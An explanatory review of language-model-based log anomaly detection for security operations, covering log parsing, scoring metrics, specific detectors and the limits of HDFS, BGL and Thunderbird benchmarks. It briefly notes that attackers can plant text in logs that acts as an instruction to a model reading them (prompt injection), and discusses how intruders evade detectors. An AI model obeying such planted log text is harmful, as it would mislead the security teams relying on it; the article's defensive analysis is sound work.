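# Large language models as detectors of anomalies in system logs: how reliable they are, and why benchmark scores do not carry over to security operations

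## What is a log anomaly, and how is a detector judged?

Log anomaly detection is the automated search of computer logs for entries that depart from a system's normal behaviour. A log is a program's running record of its own activity, such as a login it accepted, a file it deleted or a disk that did not respond. Engineers use anomaly detection to find failing hardware and software bugs, and security teams use it to look for break-ins. Large systems produce far too many entries for people to read by eye. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies that collect tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

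Older detectors count log messages or learn their usual order. Since about 2021, researchers have increasingly based detectors on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) found 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply such models to logs. The number of papers rose sharply in 2024, and anomaly detection was one of the two most common tasks. Many researchers report near-perfect scores on public test data. How useful such a score is to a security team depends on what the test treated as an anomaly and which errors the score counts.

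### From log lines to templates and sessions

Most log lines come from a print statement in a program's source code, with fixed words and slots for values. Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026), in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, give the example of sshd, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux machines. One statement in its code amounts to "Accepted %s for %s from %s port %d", and the program fills the slots with the login method, the user, the network address and the port number. The four invented lines below imitate its format:

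```
09:14:02 sshd[2107]: Failed password for root from 10.0.0.8 port 50122
09:14:05 sshd[2107]: Failed password for root from 10.0.0.8 port 50122
09:14:09 sshd[2107]: Accepted password for root from 10.0.0.8 port 50122
09:14:09 sshd[2107]: session opened for user root
```

Each line is one log event. The time and the process name at the front form a header, and the content follows. Stripping the variable values out of the content leaves a template, and engineers call this step log parsing. The four lines reduce to three templates:

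| | Template | Values removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | `Failed password for * from * port *` | root, 10.0.0.8, 50122 |
| B | `Accepted * for * from * port *` | password, root, 10.0.0.8, 50122 |
| C | `session opened for user *` | root |

The number 2107 identifies the process that handled this connection, so the four lines belong together as one session, and a detector that works on templates receives it as the sequence A, A, B, C. (Terms vary in the literature. For Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Try with Simpler*, a "log event" is the template, and the line itself is a "log message".)

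Parsing makes logs compact, but it discards the address, which may be the most useful part of the line for a security analyst. It also doesn't resolve differences in how programs word the same event. Luo and colleagues note that a failed login may appear as "Failed password for root from X" or as "authentication failure; user=root rhost=X", and they count 98 templates for sshd and 496 for the Linux audit log. Piet, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs*, had to write a 3,616-character search pattern to extract the successful connections from an SSH log. Software updates make this harder, because a reworded message produces a template that is new to the detector. Language models are appealing largely because they can often recognise that two differently worded lines describe the same thing. Some of the detectors that Ma and colleagues review skip parsing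 and work on raw or lightly cleaned lines.

Only some logs have an identifier that ties related lines together. *On the Effectiveness of Log Representation for Log-based Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes logs of both kinds. In logs from HDFS, a file system that spreads data blocks over many machines, every event includes a block number, which is used to group more than 11 million events into 575,061 sessions. Logs from the supercomputer Blue Gene/L (BGL) have no such identifier, so researchers divide them into windows by time or line count. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), a BGL window is 100 consecutive lines and counts as anomalous if any of its lines does.

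The choice of unit changes the scores, so a score per line and a score per window are not comparable, even on the same log. Suppose 10 lines in a log of 1,000 are anomalous, or 1%. If the log is split into ten equal windows, the share of anomalous windows is 10% when all 10 lines fall in one window and 100% when each window contains one. Labeling whole sessions causes a different problem. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) points out that the normal lines inside an anomalous session inherit its label, so a detector that judged line by line would be marked wrong for correctly calling them normal.

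### Anomalies, faults and attacks

Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data*, distinguish three ways in which a log event can be abnormal:

- A template anomaly shows in the fixed text, as when "Node fail to initialize" turns up among routine start-up messages.
- An attribute anomaly shows in a value, such as an address or a number.
- A contextual anomaly consists of ordinary lines in the wrong surroundings, as when a program sends mail before the mail service has started. *KRONE* (2026) contains an HDFS example in which two familiar messages appear in the reverse of their usual order.

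Wittkopp and colleagues also score how well a labelled anomaly fits each of the three types, and one line can score high on all of them. The template score is the number of anomalous lines with the line's template divided by the number of all lines with it, so a template on 90 anomalous lines and 10 normal ones scores 0.9. The attribute score applies the same formula to values, and the contextual score applies it to sets of neighbouring templates.

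Labelling a line abnormal does not identify the cause, which may be a fault (something broken), an attack (a deliberate attempt to misuse the system), or a harmless novelty, such as a new software release that prints new messages. Much of the research on log anomalies is about faults. Yang and colleagues, for instance, define the task as finding software anomalies. Wittkopp and colleagues found that two messages about a disk that was not working made up 99.4% of the labelled anomalies in the first five million lines of a log from the supercomputer Spirit. A detector that catches all of these messages monitors the disk well, but its score does not measure whether it can detect intruders.

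Attacks can also leave no anomaly of the kind a detector looks for. An intruder with a stolen password produces the same "Accepted password" line as the password's owner. *NLLog* (2026), which presents a detector for security teams, explicitly excludes attacks made up of individually harmless events whose order reveals the attack. These include some cases of "living off the land", where an intruder uses only the tools already on the machine. The detector also does not connect events across sessions or machines. This matters even for simple password guessing, because an attacker who opens a new connection for each guess leaves one failure per session, and each failure looks like a typing error.

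The four lines of the sshd session above could have come from an administrator who mistyped a password twice or from an intruder who guessed it on the third attempt. To tell which, an analyst would need to know whose machine has the address 10.0.0.8 and whether the administrator was at work that morning.

### From event to analyst

The people who ask such questions work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Ndichu and colleagues divide its work into what happens before and after an alert is raised. Upstream, detectors read events and raise alerts. Some apply fixed rules, some watch network traffic or individual computers, and some look for anomalies. Downstream, people or programs decide which alerts deserve attention. Many organisations gather logs and alerts in one searchable store, called a security information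 and event management (SIEM) system.

The first decision after an alert is triage, in which a tier-1 analyst, often a junior one, either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to tier 2 for a full investigation. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes two further tiers: tier-3 analysts handle major incidents and hunt for threats that raised no alert, and tier 4 manages the centre. Closing an alert is the risky step. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack dismissed at tier 1 can continue.

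Most alerts are harmless, and many of those are not detector errors in the ordinary sense. Tsegai and colleagues describe "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. In their test set of 1,247 alerts, successful logins to a mail server account for 433 of the 1,022 benign ones. Identifying benign triggers takes local knowledge. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu and East China Normal University developed *REFINE* (2026) for a working SOC. They report that triage there depends on which machines matter most, what the business is doing, how analysts handled similar alerts before, and how much risk is acceptable, all of which change over time.

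A language model can be used before or after an alert is raised. Before an alert, it reads the logs itself. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), three models classified 75 scenarios as normal or anomalous, using logs from individual computers. Luo and colleagues consider language models too slow and too expensive to run on every line of a production log. Piet and colleagues warn that attackers can influence what a log contains, so they can plant text in it that acts as an instruction to the model (prompt injection).

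Downstream, the model judges alerts that other tools raised. In the experiments of Tsegai and colleagues it starts from a single alert, searches the SIEM for related activity, and then closes or escalates. (Luo and colleagues use a model for neither job. Theirs writes a search program for each question an analyst asks, and ordinary code then scans the log.)

A triage model receives only the attacks that upstream tools have flagged, so its score can overstate the share of all attacks that reach analysts. If those tools raise alerts for 80% of attacks and the model escalates 90% of those attacks, analysts hear about 72% of all attacks, while a test of the model alone would show 90%.

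A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict words from their context. Log researchers use both models such as BERT, which turn text into numbers that a simpler program can classify, and models such as the GPT family, which write text in reply. Prompting means giving the model its task in words, perhaps with a few examples of normal and abnormal logs, without changing the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task, which changes its internal parameters. It can make a large difference for small models. In *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026), three small models had an accuracy of 7% to 8% before fine-tuning because they labelled nearly everything suspicious. After fine-tuning, the best found 97.0% of the suspicious sessions and the weakest 39.5%.

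### Scoring a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 sessions, of which 30 are anomalous. A detector flags 40 sessions, 27 of them correctly, so it raises 13 false alarms, misses 3 anomalies and correctly leaves 957 normal sessions unflagged. The table gives the usual metrics calculated from those four counts. It also covers a more cautious detector, which flags 22 sessions, 20 of them correctly, and a useless one that never flags anything.

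| Metric | Definition | Detector | Cautious detector | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged sessions that are anomalous | 27/40 = 0.675 | 20/22 = 0.91 | undefined |
| Recall | Share of anomalous sessions that the detector flags | 27/30 = 0.90 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 0 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | Share of normal sessions that the detector flags | 13/970 = 0.013 | 2/970 = 0.002 | 0 |
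| Accuracy | Share of all sessions that the detector classifies correctly | 984/1,000 = 0.984 | 988/1,000 = 0.988 | 970/1,000 = 0.97 |

Accuracy is nearly useless here because a detector that flags nothing scores 0.97. F1 is better, and researchers quote it most, but it doesn't show how a detector balances false alarms against missed anomalies. The first two detectors tie at 0.77, although the cautious one misses ten anomalies and the other misses three. A security team would rarely consider them equally good, because eleven extra false alarms take some analyst time, while any of the seven extra misses could be a break-in.

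Many detectors give each session a suspicion score, and someone then has to choose the threshold above which a session is flagged. Average precision measures the quality of the ranking without a threshold. It is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each real anomaly, with sessions sorted from most to least suspicious. If a test has three anomalies, at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of anomalies in the data, which would be about 0.03 for the 1,000 sessions above.

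That share also affects F1, because precision falls as anomalies get rarer even if the detector stays the same. *From Noise to Signal* has an unusually high share of anomalies, at 51 of 75 scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest of its three models, caught 45 of them with 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.92. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 35 with 1 false alarm, for an F1 of 0.80, slightly below the 0.81 that a program would get by flagging all 75 scenarios.

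The third model, GPT-OSS 20B, has a false-positive rate of zero, but this also needs scrutiny because the scoring counted a missing answer on a normal scenario as correct. The model gave a valid answer for only 22 of the 75 scenarios, and 16 of those answers were correct detections. So at most 6 of the 24 normal scenarios scored as correct had a valid answer.

These metrics all count units, and a unit may be a line, a window, an alert or a whole attack case. The alerts that Tsegai and colleagues collected include 225 from a single attack campaign. Of these, 220 come from noisy scanning of web servers, 3 from scanning for other services, and 2 from the moment the intruder gained administrator rights. A triage model that escalated all the web scanning alerts and closed the other five would have a recall of 0.98 by alert, despite missing both alerts about administrator rights. Its recall by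 attack case would be 1, because all 225 alerts count as one case. Whether that is a success depends on whether the analyst who receives the scanning alerts goes on to find the rest of the attack.

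## How does a language model decide that a log is anomalous?

A language model outputs probabilities or text, which a detector must convert into a yes-or-no decision. Some detectors learn what a system's normal logs look like and flag logs that fit that pattern poorly. Others learn from logs that people have labelled normal or anomalous. Many newer designs skip training and either give the log to a general-purpose model or have such a model write detection rules.

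### Predicting the next template

The oldest of these approaches treats a log as a language whose words are templates. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) trains an LSTM, an older type of neural network that carries a memory along a sequence, to predict the next template from the few before it. All the training logs come from normal operation. In the paper's example, a small log parses into templates 22, 5, 11, 9, 11 and 26. With a window of three, this log gives three training pairs: 22, 5, 11 is followed by 9; 5, 11, 9 by 11; and 11, 9, 11 by 26.

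After training, the network gives every known template a probability of coming next. DeepLog flags an event if its template is not among the K most probable. K usually has to be larger than 1 because more than one event can normally come next. For example, a program connecting to another machine may log either "Waiting for * to respond" or "Connected to *".

K also sets how strict the detector is. Take the sshd session A, A, B, C, in which two failed passwords precede an accepted one and an opened session. Suppose a trained model ranks the true templates like this (the ranks are invented):

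| Events so far | True next template | Its rank among the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 |
| A, A | B | 3 |
| A, A, B | C | 1 |

With K = 1, the detector flags the second failure and the successful login. With K = 2 it flags only the login, and with K = 3 it flags nothing. A small K therefore tends to give high recall and low precision, and a large K tends to do the reverse. The detector cannot distinguish a clumsy administrator from an intruder here at any value of K, because both leave the same four templates.

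Later researchers replaced the LSTM with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In *LogBERT*, Guo, Yuan and Wu (2021) hide a random share of the templates in a session and train a network to predict each hidden template from the events on both sides. A second training objective pulls the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent normal sessions towards a common centre. At test time, LogBERT hides templates again, counts a miss whenever the true template is not among the top candidates, and flags the session if the misses exceed a set number. Since it hides only some of the events, it does not directly check an odd event that stays visible.

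In *LogGPT*, Han, Yuan and Trabelsi (2023) predict log templates from left to right, using everything earlier in the session. They noticed that older detectors are trained to give the exact next template a high probability, but detect anomalies by checking only whether that template is among the top K predictions. So they add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model receives +1 when the true template is in the top K and −1 when it is not.

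LogGPT sets K to half the number of templates in the training data, or 80 on BGL and 452 on the supercomputer log Thunderbird. A large K helps limit false alarms, because a single event outside the top K flags the whole session, and long sessions offer many chances for one. Suppose each normal event had a 0.1% chance of falling outside the top K, independently of the others. About 2% of normal sessions with 19 events, the average length in the HDFS data that Han and colleagues used, would then raise a false alarm. With 166 events, the average in their Thunderbird data, it would be about 15%. When they varied K, recall on HDFS and BGL began to drop once K passed roughly 40% of the templates, but recall on Thunderbird hardly changed, so a K that works on one log may be a poor choice for another.

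Despite their names, LogBERT and LogGPT process template numbers rather than English text. Guo and colleagues initialize the vector for each template randomly, so the model receives "Node fail to initialize" only as a number, without its wording. In *LogLLaMA*, Yang and Harris (2025) start from LLaMA 2, which was pretrained on ordinary text. But Guan, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *LogLLM* that LogLLaMA's input is still a sequence of template numbers.

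The main weakness of next-template detectors is that they flag harmless novelty. They have not learned to predict templates that never occurred in training, so a new template usually triggers an alarm regardless of its meaning. Guan and colleagues split several logs by time and found that 41% of the templates in the later part of BGL were new, as were 83% in Thunderbird. They also fitted a parser to the log of another supercomputer, Liberty, using messages from the first half of 2005. Only 0.006% of messages matched no known template in August, but 49% did in September and 86% in October. A next-template detector trained in June would probably have raised alarms for most of October, whether or not anything was wrong.

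Du and colleagues partly address this problem by letting users report false alarms. DeepLog then adjusts its weights so that it treats the new pattern as normal. This should help after a software release, but an analyst who mistook an attack for a false alarm would train DeepLog to ignore that attack.

All these detectors need a parser and clean normal data. In experiments, researchers can easily get clean data by using the labels to pick out normal sessions. A security team would have to assume that some past period was free of intruders. If it wasn't, the model would learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

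DeepLog has one check that LogBERT and LogGPT lack. For each template, a separate model tracks the values in the message and the time since the previous event, so "Took 0.61 seconds to deallocate network" can raise an alarm if the delay is unusual. Du and colleagues intended this check to catch denial-of-service attacks, which slow a system down but may not change the order of its messages.

### Perplexity

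The top-K rule ignores how improbable an event was. A template that just misses the list counts the same as one with a probability near zero. Perplexity keeps that information. For a sequence of T items, where p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the model gave to the items that actually occurred:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T )

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the events in a session. Suppose a model gives the three events of a session probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their product is 0.504, so the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.504, or about 1.26. If the last event had a probability of 0.01 instead, the product would be 0.0072 and the perplexity about 5.2, roughly the same as if the model had given every event a probability of one in five. A detector flags any session whose perplexity is above a chosen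 threshold.

*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector, CAPTAIN, built to find intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. It works on the text of each log entry, so it needs no template parser, and the items in the formula are tokens (words or pieces of words). One small language model reads the current entry and the entries before it. A connecting module condenses its output into a few "context tokens", which a second model, Qwen3-0.6B, uses to compute the perplexity of the current entry. The same entry can therefore get different scores depending on the entries before it. CAPTAIN then smooths the scores over time.

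The training data contains only benign logs, and the method assumes that attacks differ from them in vocabulary, syntax or context. When they do, CAPTAIN can use details that a template would discard, such as a strange file name. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and runs everyday commands may leave entries with low perplexity, and a rare but legitimate maintenance job may produce entries with high perplexity.

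Averaging can also hide one very improbable item in a long sequence. If 29 items in a sequence of 30 have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.01, the perplexity is 1.29, barely above the 1.26 of the harmless session. *LAnoBERT* (2021) describes a variant that is less affected by this problem. It hides each position in turn, records how badly the model predicts it, and calculates the score from the top k values instead of all of them.

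Smoothing has a similar effect across entries. Otsu and colleagues use it because attack traces in their data come in bursts, and a burst stands out better without random fluctuations. But a lone attack event would lose most of its signal. If a single entry scores 5.2 and its four neighbours each score 1.26, a plain average over the five is about 2.05.

A team also has to choose the threshold. Using only normal logs, it can set the threshold so that, say, 1% of normal entries exceed it, but without examples of attacks it cannot tell how many attacks will stay below it. The same limitation applies to choosing K.

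### Training a classifier on labelled logs

Du and colleagues decided against training on labelled anomalies because they wanted to detect kinds that nobody had seen before. Guan and colleagues take the opposite course. Their detector, LogLLM, combines two pretrained language models and learns from sequences that carry a label, normal or anomalous. It works in three steps:

1. Search patterns replace account names, addresses, file paths and other variable values with a placeholder. This takes the place of a parser.
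2. BERT turns each message into one vector of 768 numbers. A small connecting layer converts it into the 4,096 numbers that the second model, Llama 3 8B, takes as the equivalent of one token.
3. Llama receives the message vectors between two pieces of ordinary text, a short introduction and the question whether the sequence is normal or anomalous. It replies with one of two fixed sentences.

Because each message takes only one position, a window of 100 messages fits in memory. When Guan and colleagues fed Llama the full text of BGL windows, they ran out of memory.

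Training raises the probability of the sentence that matches the label. The first stage teaches Llama the answer format with about 1,000 examples, the second trains BERT and the connecting layer, and the third trains everything together. When the researchers skipped the first stage but kept the other two, average F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.66. They attribute the drop to misleading corrections that Llama sends back to BERT when it has not yet learned the answer format.

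Adjusting all eight billion of Llama's parameters would take far more memory than one graphics card has. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. If W is a matrix of weights, the adapted model uses W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two smaller matrices. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. W contains 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, the value Guan and colleagues chose for Llama, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. LogLLM uses a variant called QLoRA, which also stores the frozen weights in a compressed 4-bit form.

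LoRA works only if a correction of this simple form is enough for the task, and for public log data it seems to be. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) compared several ways of adapting a model. LoRA changed about 0.13% of the parameters and came within 0.2 percentage points of the average F1 of a method that retrained about 6%.

Classifiers have more trouble detecting anomalies that are rare in the training data. In LogLLM's Thunderbird data, only 837 of 79,997 training windows (about 1%) were anomalous. When trained on this data unchanged, the model classified every window as normal. Guan and colleagues therefore repeat the rarer class until it makes up 30% of the training data, so each anomalous window appears about 40 times. This removes the bias towards "normal" but adds no new kinds of anomaly to the training data.

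Unlike LogBERT and LogGPT, LogLLM reads the words in log messages. When Guan and colleagues replaced the messages with template numbers, its average F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.59. A model that reads text can relate a new message about a broken disk to the disk messages it already has labels for, so it depends much less on having seen the exact template before.

A model trained on labelled logs depends on new anomalies resembling the labelled ones in wording or order. It has no basis for flagging an unfamiliar kind of attack made up of ordinary messages. If the labels come from engineers who marked hardware faults, the model learns to find hardware faults. Errors in the labels also matter. When Li and colleagues corrupted part of the data, label errors reduced a LoRA-trained model's performance more than disturbances in the log's structure did.

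LogLLM's first step, like template parsing, removes the account name and address from a login message. This improved results on the four public logs, where the average F1 fell to 0.90 when the model was given raw messages. Guan and colleagues argue that the removed values are mostly random and confuse the model. That is plausible for detecting supercomputer faults, but less so for detecting the use of stolen passwords.

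### Asking a general-purpose model

Prompting needs no training, and its simplest form needs no labels. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives typical prompts. The basic one tells the model to act as a system reliability engineer and classify a log sequence as normal or anomalous (zero-shot prompting). A longer one adds one, three or five labelled examples (few-shot prompting). The fullest version describes the system that produced the log, gives timestamps and event frequencies, and lists words that often signal trouble, such as "error", "fatal" and "exception". Another option is to tell the model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting).

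A prompted model writes whichever verdict its training and the prompt make more probable, without a K or an explicit threshold. Small additions to the prompt can change that verdict. In the BGL tests by Li and colleagues, adding examples raised recall from 50% to 87% but lowered precision from 78% to 55%. On Thunderbird, recall fell and precision rose. So part of the effect of the examples was to change how readily the model answered "anomalous", rather than how well it distinguished anomalous logs from normal ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped little, with an average F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.58 with no examples and 0.99 with LoRA fine-tuning. The prompted models' scores may also be too high, because the researchers excluded replies that contained no valid verdict.

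The approach relies on log messages meaning the same thing on the local system as similar words do in the model's training text. When they do, as is often the case, a prompted model can interpret a message that no detector has processed before. But BGL contains the line "instruction cache parity error corrected", which the machine logged as routine information. A prompt that lists "error" as a warning sign makes a false alarm on this line more likely. A model can also miss a real incident. "Accepted password for root" reads like a normal login, but it is an incident at a company that forbids password logins to the root account.

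A prompt can state such a rule. Someone has to know it, though, write it down, and change it when the practice changes.

### Retrieving similar past logs

Retrieval supplies some of this local knowledge automatically. Before the model classifies a new log, a program searches past logs for the most similar entries and adds them to the prompt.

*Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) describes two ways of organising retrieval. Both use a store of 20,000 past entries from each log and a second store of background knowledge. In the one-step version, the program consults both stores for every entry. In the two-step version, the model first judges the entry alone, and the program consults the stores only if the model does not answer "normal" with high confidence. This saves work, but it means that the model judges attacks that look harmless on their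 own without seeing the history. For example, a root login might pass the first step even if the history would have shown that root never logs in from that address.

Some detectors use the retrieved logs without asking a model for a written verdict. RAPID, for example, uses a language model only to turn messages into vectors, then measures how far a new sequence lies from stored ones. EagerLog instead passes the retrieved sequences to a model that writes a verdict. Guan and colleagues tested both against their own system. On BGL, RAPID found only 40% of the anomalous windows, while EagerLog found all of them, but more than half of its alarms were false. Guan and colleagues attribute RAPID's weakness to its reliance on distances, which do not explicitly capture how messages in a sequence depend on each other. They attribute EagerLog's to the small number of retrieved sequences, which cannot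 represent every form that an anomaly takes. Both explanations are plausible, although they come from the developers of a competing system.

RAPID and EagerLog need no model training, but like DeepLog, they need a clean history. If nobody noticed an earlier break-in, its logs are stored as examples of normal behaviour. Retrieval also assumes that logs with similar text should get similar verdicts. Two logins that differ only in the address are nearly identical as text, so the closest matches to an intruder's login will mostly be harmless ones. The model can notice the difference only if the program kept the address.

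### Writing rules in advance, or calling the model only on hard cases

Running a large model on every window is expensive, so some designs use it for only part of the work. *CodeAD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) has the model write detection rules in Python, which ordinary code then runs on live logs. The model derives these rules from labelled windows of 20 lines. A program groups windows that share common words, picks one as an anchor, and assembles five normal and five anomalous windows that are closely similar. The model compares the two sets and writes a function that tells them apart.

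Next, a program runs the function on those ten windows. If the function crashes or gives a wrong answer, the model repairs it. The program then tests it on the rest of the training data. If it recognises too few windows, perhaps because it looks for one specific address, the model writes a more general version. Finally, the function is discarded if it mislabels even one window of the opposite kind in a separate validation set.

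One of the resulting rules for Thunderbird flags a window if a line reports a particular network failure with return code −254, or if ten or more lines contain "Connection refused" or "Inappropriate ioctl for device". An engineer can read, dispute and change such a rule, but cannot do this with LogLLM's weights. Because no language model reads the live log, prompt injection through the log cannot work.

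CodeAD keeps separate rules for normal and anomalous windows and applies the normal ones first. It classifies a window as normal if it matches any of these. It checks the rest against the anomaly rules, and classifies a window that matches no rule as normal too. Huang and colleagues chose this default to limit false alarms, reasoning that anomalies are rare. As a result, CodeAD misses a new kind of attack that matches no rule, whereas DeepLog would probably have flagged it for its unfamiliar templates. CodeAD can also miss an attack that its anomaly rules cover, because those rules never run on a window in which routine activity satisfies a normal rule. The validation step guards against this second problem only for the anomalies in the labelled data.

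*KRONE* uses a language model on live logs only for patterns that a simpler check does not recognise. It first parses the log and has a language model split each template into an entity, an action and a status. In "Open session started", the entity is "session", the action is "open" and the status is "started". KRONE uses these labels to cut a long sequence into short segments at three levels. A normal login might contain the entities session, authentication and communication in that order, with a few actions under each entity and a status or two under each action.

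KRONE stores every segment that occurs in its training data, which consists of normal sequences. At test time, it starts at the lowest level and looks for an exact match for each segment among the stored ones. If it finds a match, the segment passes. Otherwise, the model receives summaries of the segment and of the most similar normal segments, and returns a verdict and an explanation. Once it finds an anomalous segment, KRONE flags the whole sequence and stops searching. In the experiments, the model processed only 1.1% to 3.3% of the test data.

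DeepLog tends to flag an unfamiliar pattern automatically, whereas KRONE reduces false alarms by giving the model a chance to recognise the pattern as harmless. However, KRONE saves each judgement and reuses it whenever the same log segment recurs, so it also repeats the model's mistakes.

The exact match is fast because it treats every known segment as safe. KRONE should detect a program that starts communicating without authenticating, since the stored segments would not include a step straight from session to communication. But an intruder with a stolen password authenticates in the usual order, so every segment matches and KRONE never sends the case to the model.

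## How good are the benchmark scores, and what do they measure?

Researchers test most log anomaly detectors on a few public logs, mainly HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird. Well-tuned language models reach an average F1 of about 0.99 on these three, but the anomalies in them are system faults rather than attacks. High scores on HDFS also don't require a language model, since a program that only looks up stored sessions scores 0.997. On BGL, several detectors' scores fall by more than half when the test logs come from a later period than the training logs.

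### Old logs of system faults

HDFS comes from a file system that ran on rented Amazon servers. Each session follows one block of data as machines receive, copy and delete it. BGL and Thunderbird contain messages from two supercomputers. Thunderbird was at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. All three logs are old. *Deep Learning or Classical Machine Learning?* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) prints example HDFS lines from November 2008, and Guan and colleagues print BGL lines from June 2005. The study that introduced both supercomputer logs appeared in 2007.

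The counts below come from Yu and colleagues and from *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, except those for the Thunderbird windows, which come from *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022).

| | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 11.2 million lines | 4.7 million lines | 211 million lines, of which most studies use about 10 million |
| What the labels apply to | Whole sessions | Single lines | Single lines |
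| Labelled anomalies | 16,838 of 575,061 sessions (2.9%) | 348,460 lines (7.3%) | 353,794 of 10 million lines (3.5%) |
| Anomalous windows of 100 lines | not applicable | 4,802 of 47,479 (10.1%) | 843 of 99,593 (0.8%) |

Wei Xu and colleagues, who released HDFS in 2009, labelled whole sessions. According to Yu and colleagues, they based the labels on how often each template occurs in a session. Adam Oliner and Jon Stearley labelled the supercomputer logs line by line, using search patterns and the judgement of system administrators. In the BGL file, the first column holds either a fault category or a hyphen, which stands for a normal line. (Researchers call a line with a category an "alert", but it has nothing to do with the alerts that reach a security operations centre.)

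None of these labels marks an attack. An HDFS session contains only events that mention a particular data block, so an intruder's login would not appear in it. BGL and Thunderbird have a wider range of messages, but their labels mark what the administrators considered faults. A perfect score on all three logs shows that a detector can reproduce these labels.

Data sets with the same name can also differ. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024), who published analysis code with *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, list three versions of HDFS. They extracted 12.6 million lines from the original, but the copy in Loghub, a widely used public collection, has 11.2 million. The original BGL file has 348,698 anomalous lines, 238 more than Yu and colleagues count in a file of the same length.

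The discrepancy is much larger for Thunderbird. The 843 anomalous windows in the table could hold at most 84,300 anomalous lines, but Yu and colleagues count more than four times as many. The two studies must have used different parts of the log.

The way log lines are grouped into test units also affects the scores. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, 45% of BGL test units are anomalous when the unit is a session, about 18% when it is an hour, and 9% when it is a window of 100 lines. A program that flags every unit would have an F1 of 0.63 on the sessions and 0.16 on the 100-line windows.

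### The scores of fine-tuned and prompted models

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a comparison that covers all three logs. They trained on earlier sequences and tested on later ones. The table shows some of their F1 scores.

| Model and method | BGL | HDFS | Thunderbird | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B, fine-tuned | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
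| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.972 | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.958 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 0.983 | 0.626 | 0.103 | 0.570 |
| Prompting without examples | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.476 | 0.576 |
| Prompting with examples | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.449 | 0.598 |
| Prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.526 | 0.609 |

The choice between fine-tuning and prompting matters far more than the size of the model. DeBERTa, a BERT-style encoder with 24 layers, averaged less than 0.01 below both DeepSeek-7B and Llama 3 8B (0.991). Li and colleagues caution that the models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Still, it suggests that labelled examples from the right log would help someone choosing a detector more than billions of extra parameters would.

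On Thunderbird, the six main architectures score between 0.980 and 0.981. BART, a mid-sized model that both reads and writes text, has a precision of 96.39% and a recall of 99.95%. A model in which Li and colleagues trained only the output layer has the same precision and recall, as does one in which they trained only the normalisation layers, a tiny part of the network. Such different set-ups are unlikely to get identical results unless they rely on the same obvious cue and make much the same mistakes, so a test like this cannot show which of them is better. Storing Llama 2's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 also made no meaningful difference to its average F1 (0.990 against 0.989).

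GPT-2 Medium found only 5% of the Thunderbird anomalies, while the next larger GPT-2 found 99%. This gap looks more like the result of a failed training run than a limit of the smaller model. LogLLM failed in a similar way on Thunderbird until Guan and colleagues repeated the rare anomalies in the training data.

The prompted models are harder to judge, because Li and colleagues do not state how many normal and anomalous items they tested. Every recall they report for BGL and HDFS, including those of the prompted models, is a multiple of 1/3,000, which suggests 3,000 anomalous test items per log, or three runs over 1,000. Leaving out replies without a valid verdict therefore probably removed few or no anomalous items on these two logs, but it may have removed normal ones.

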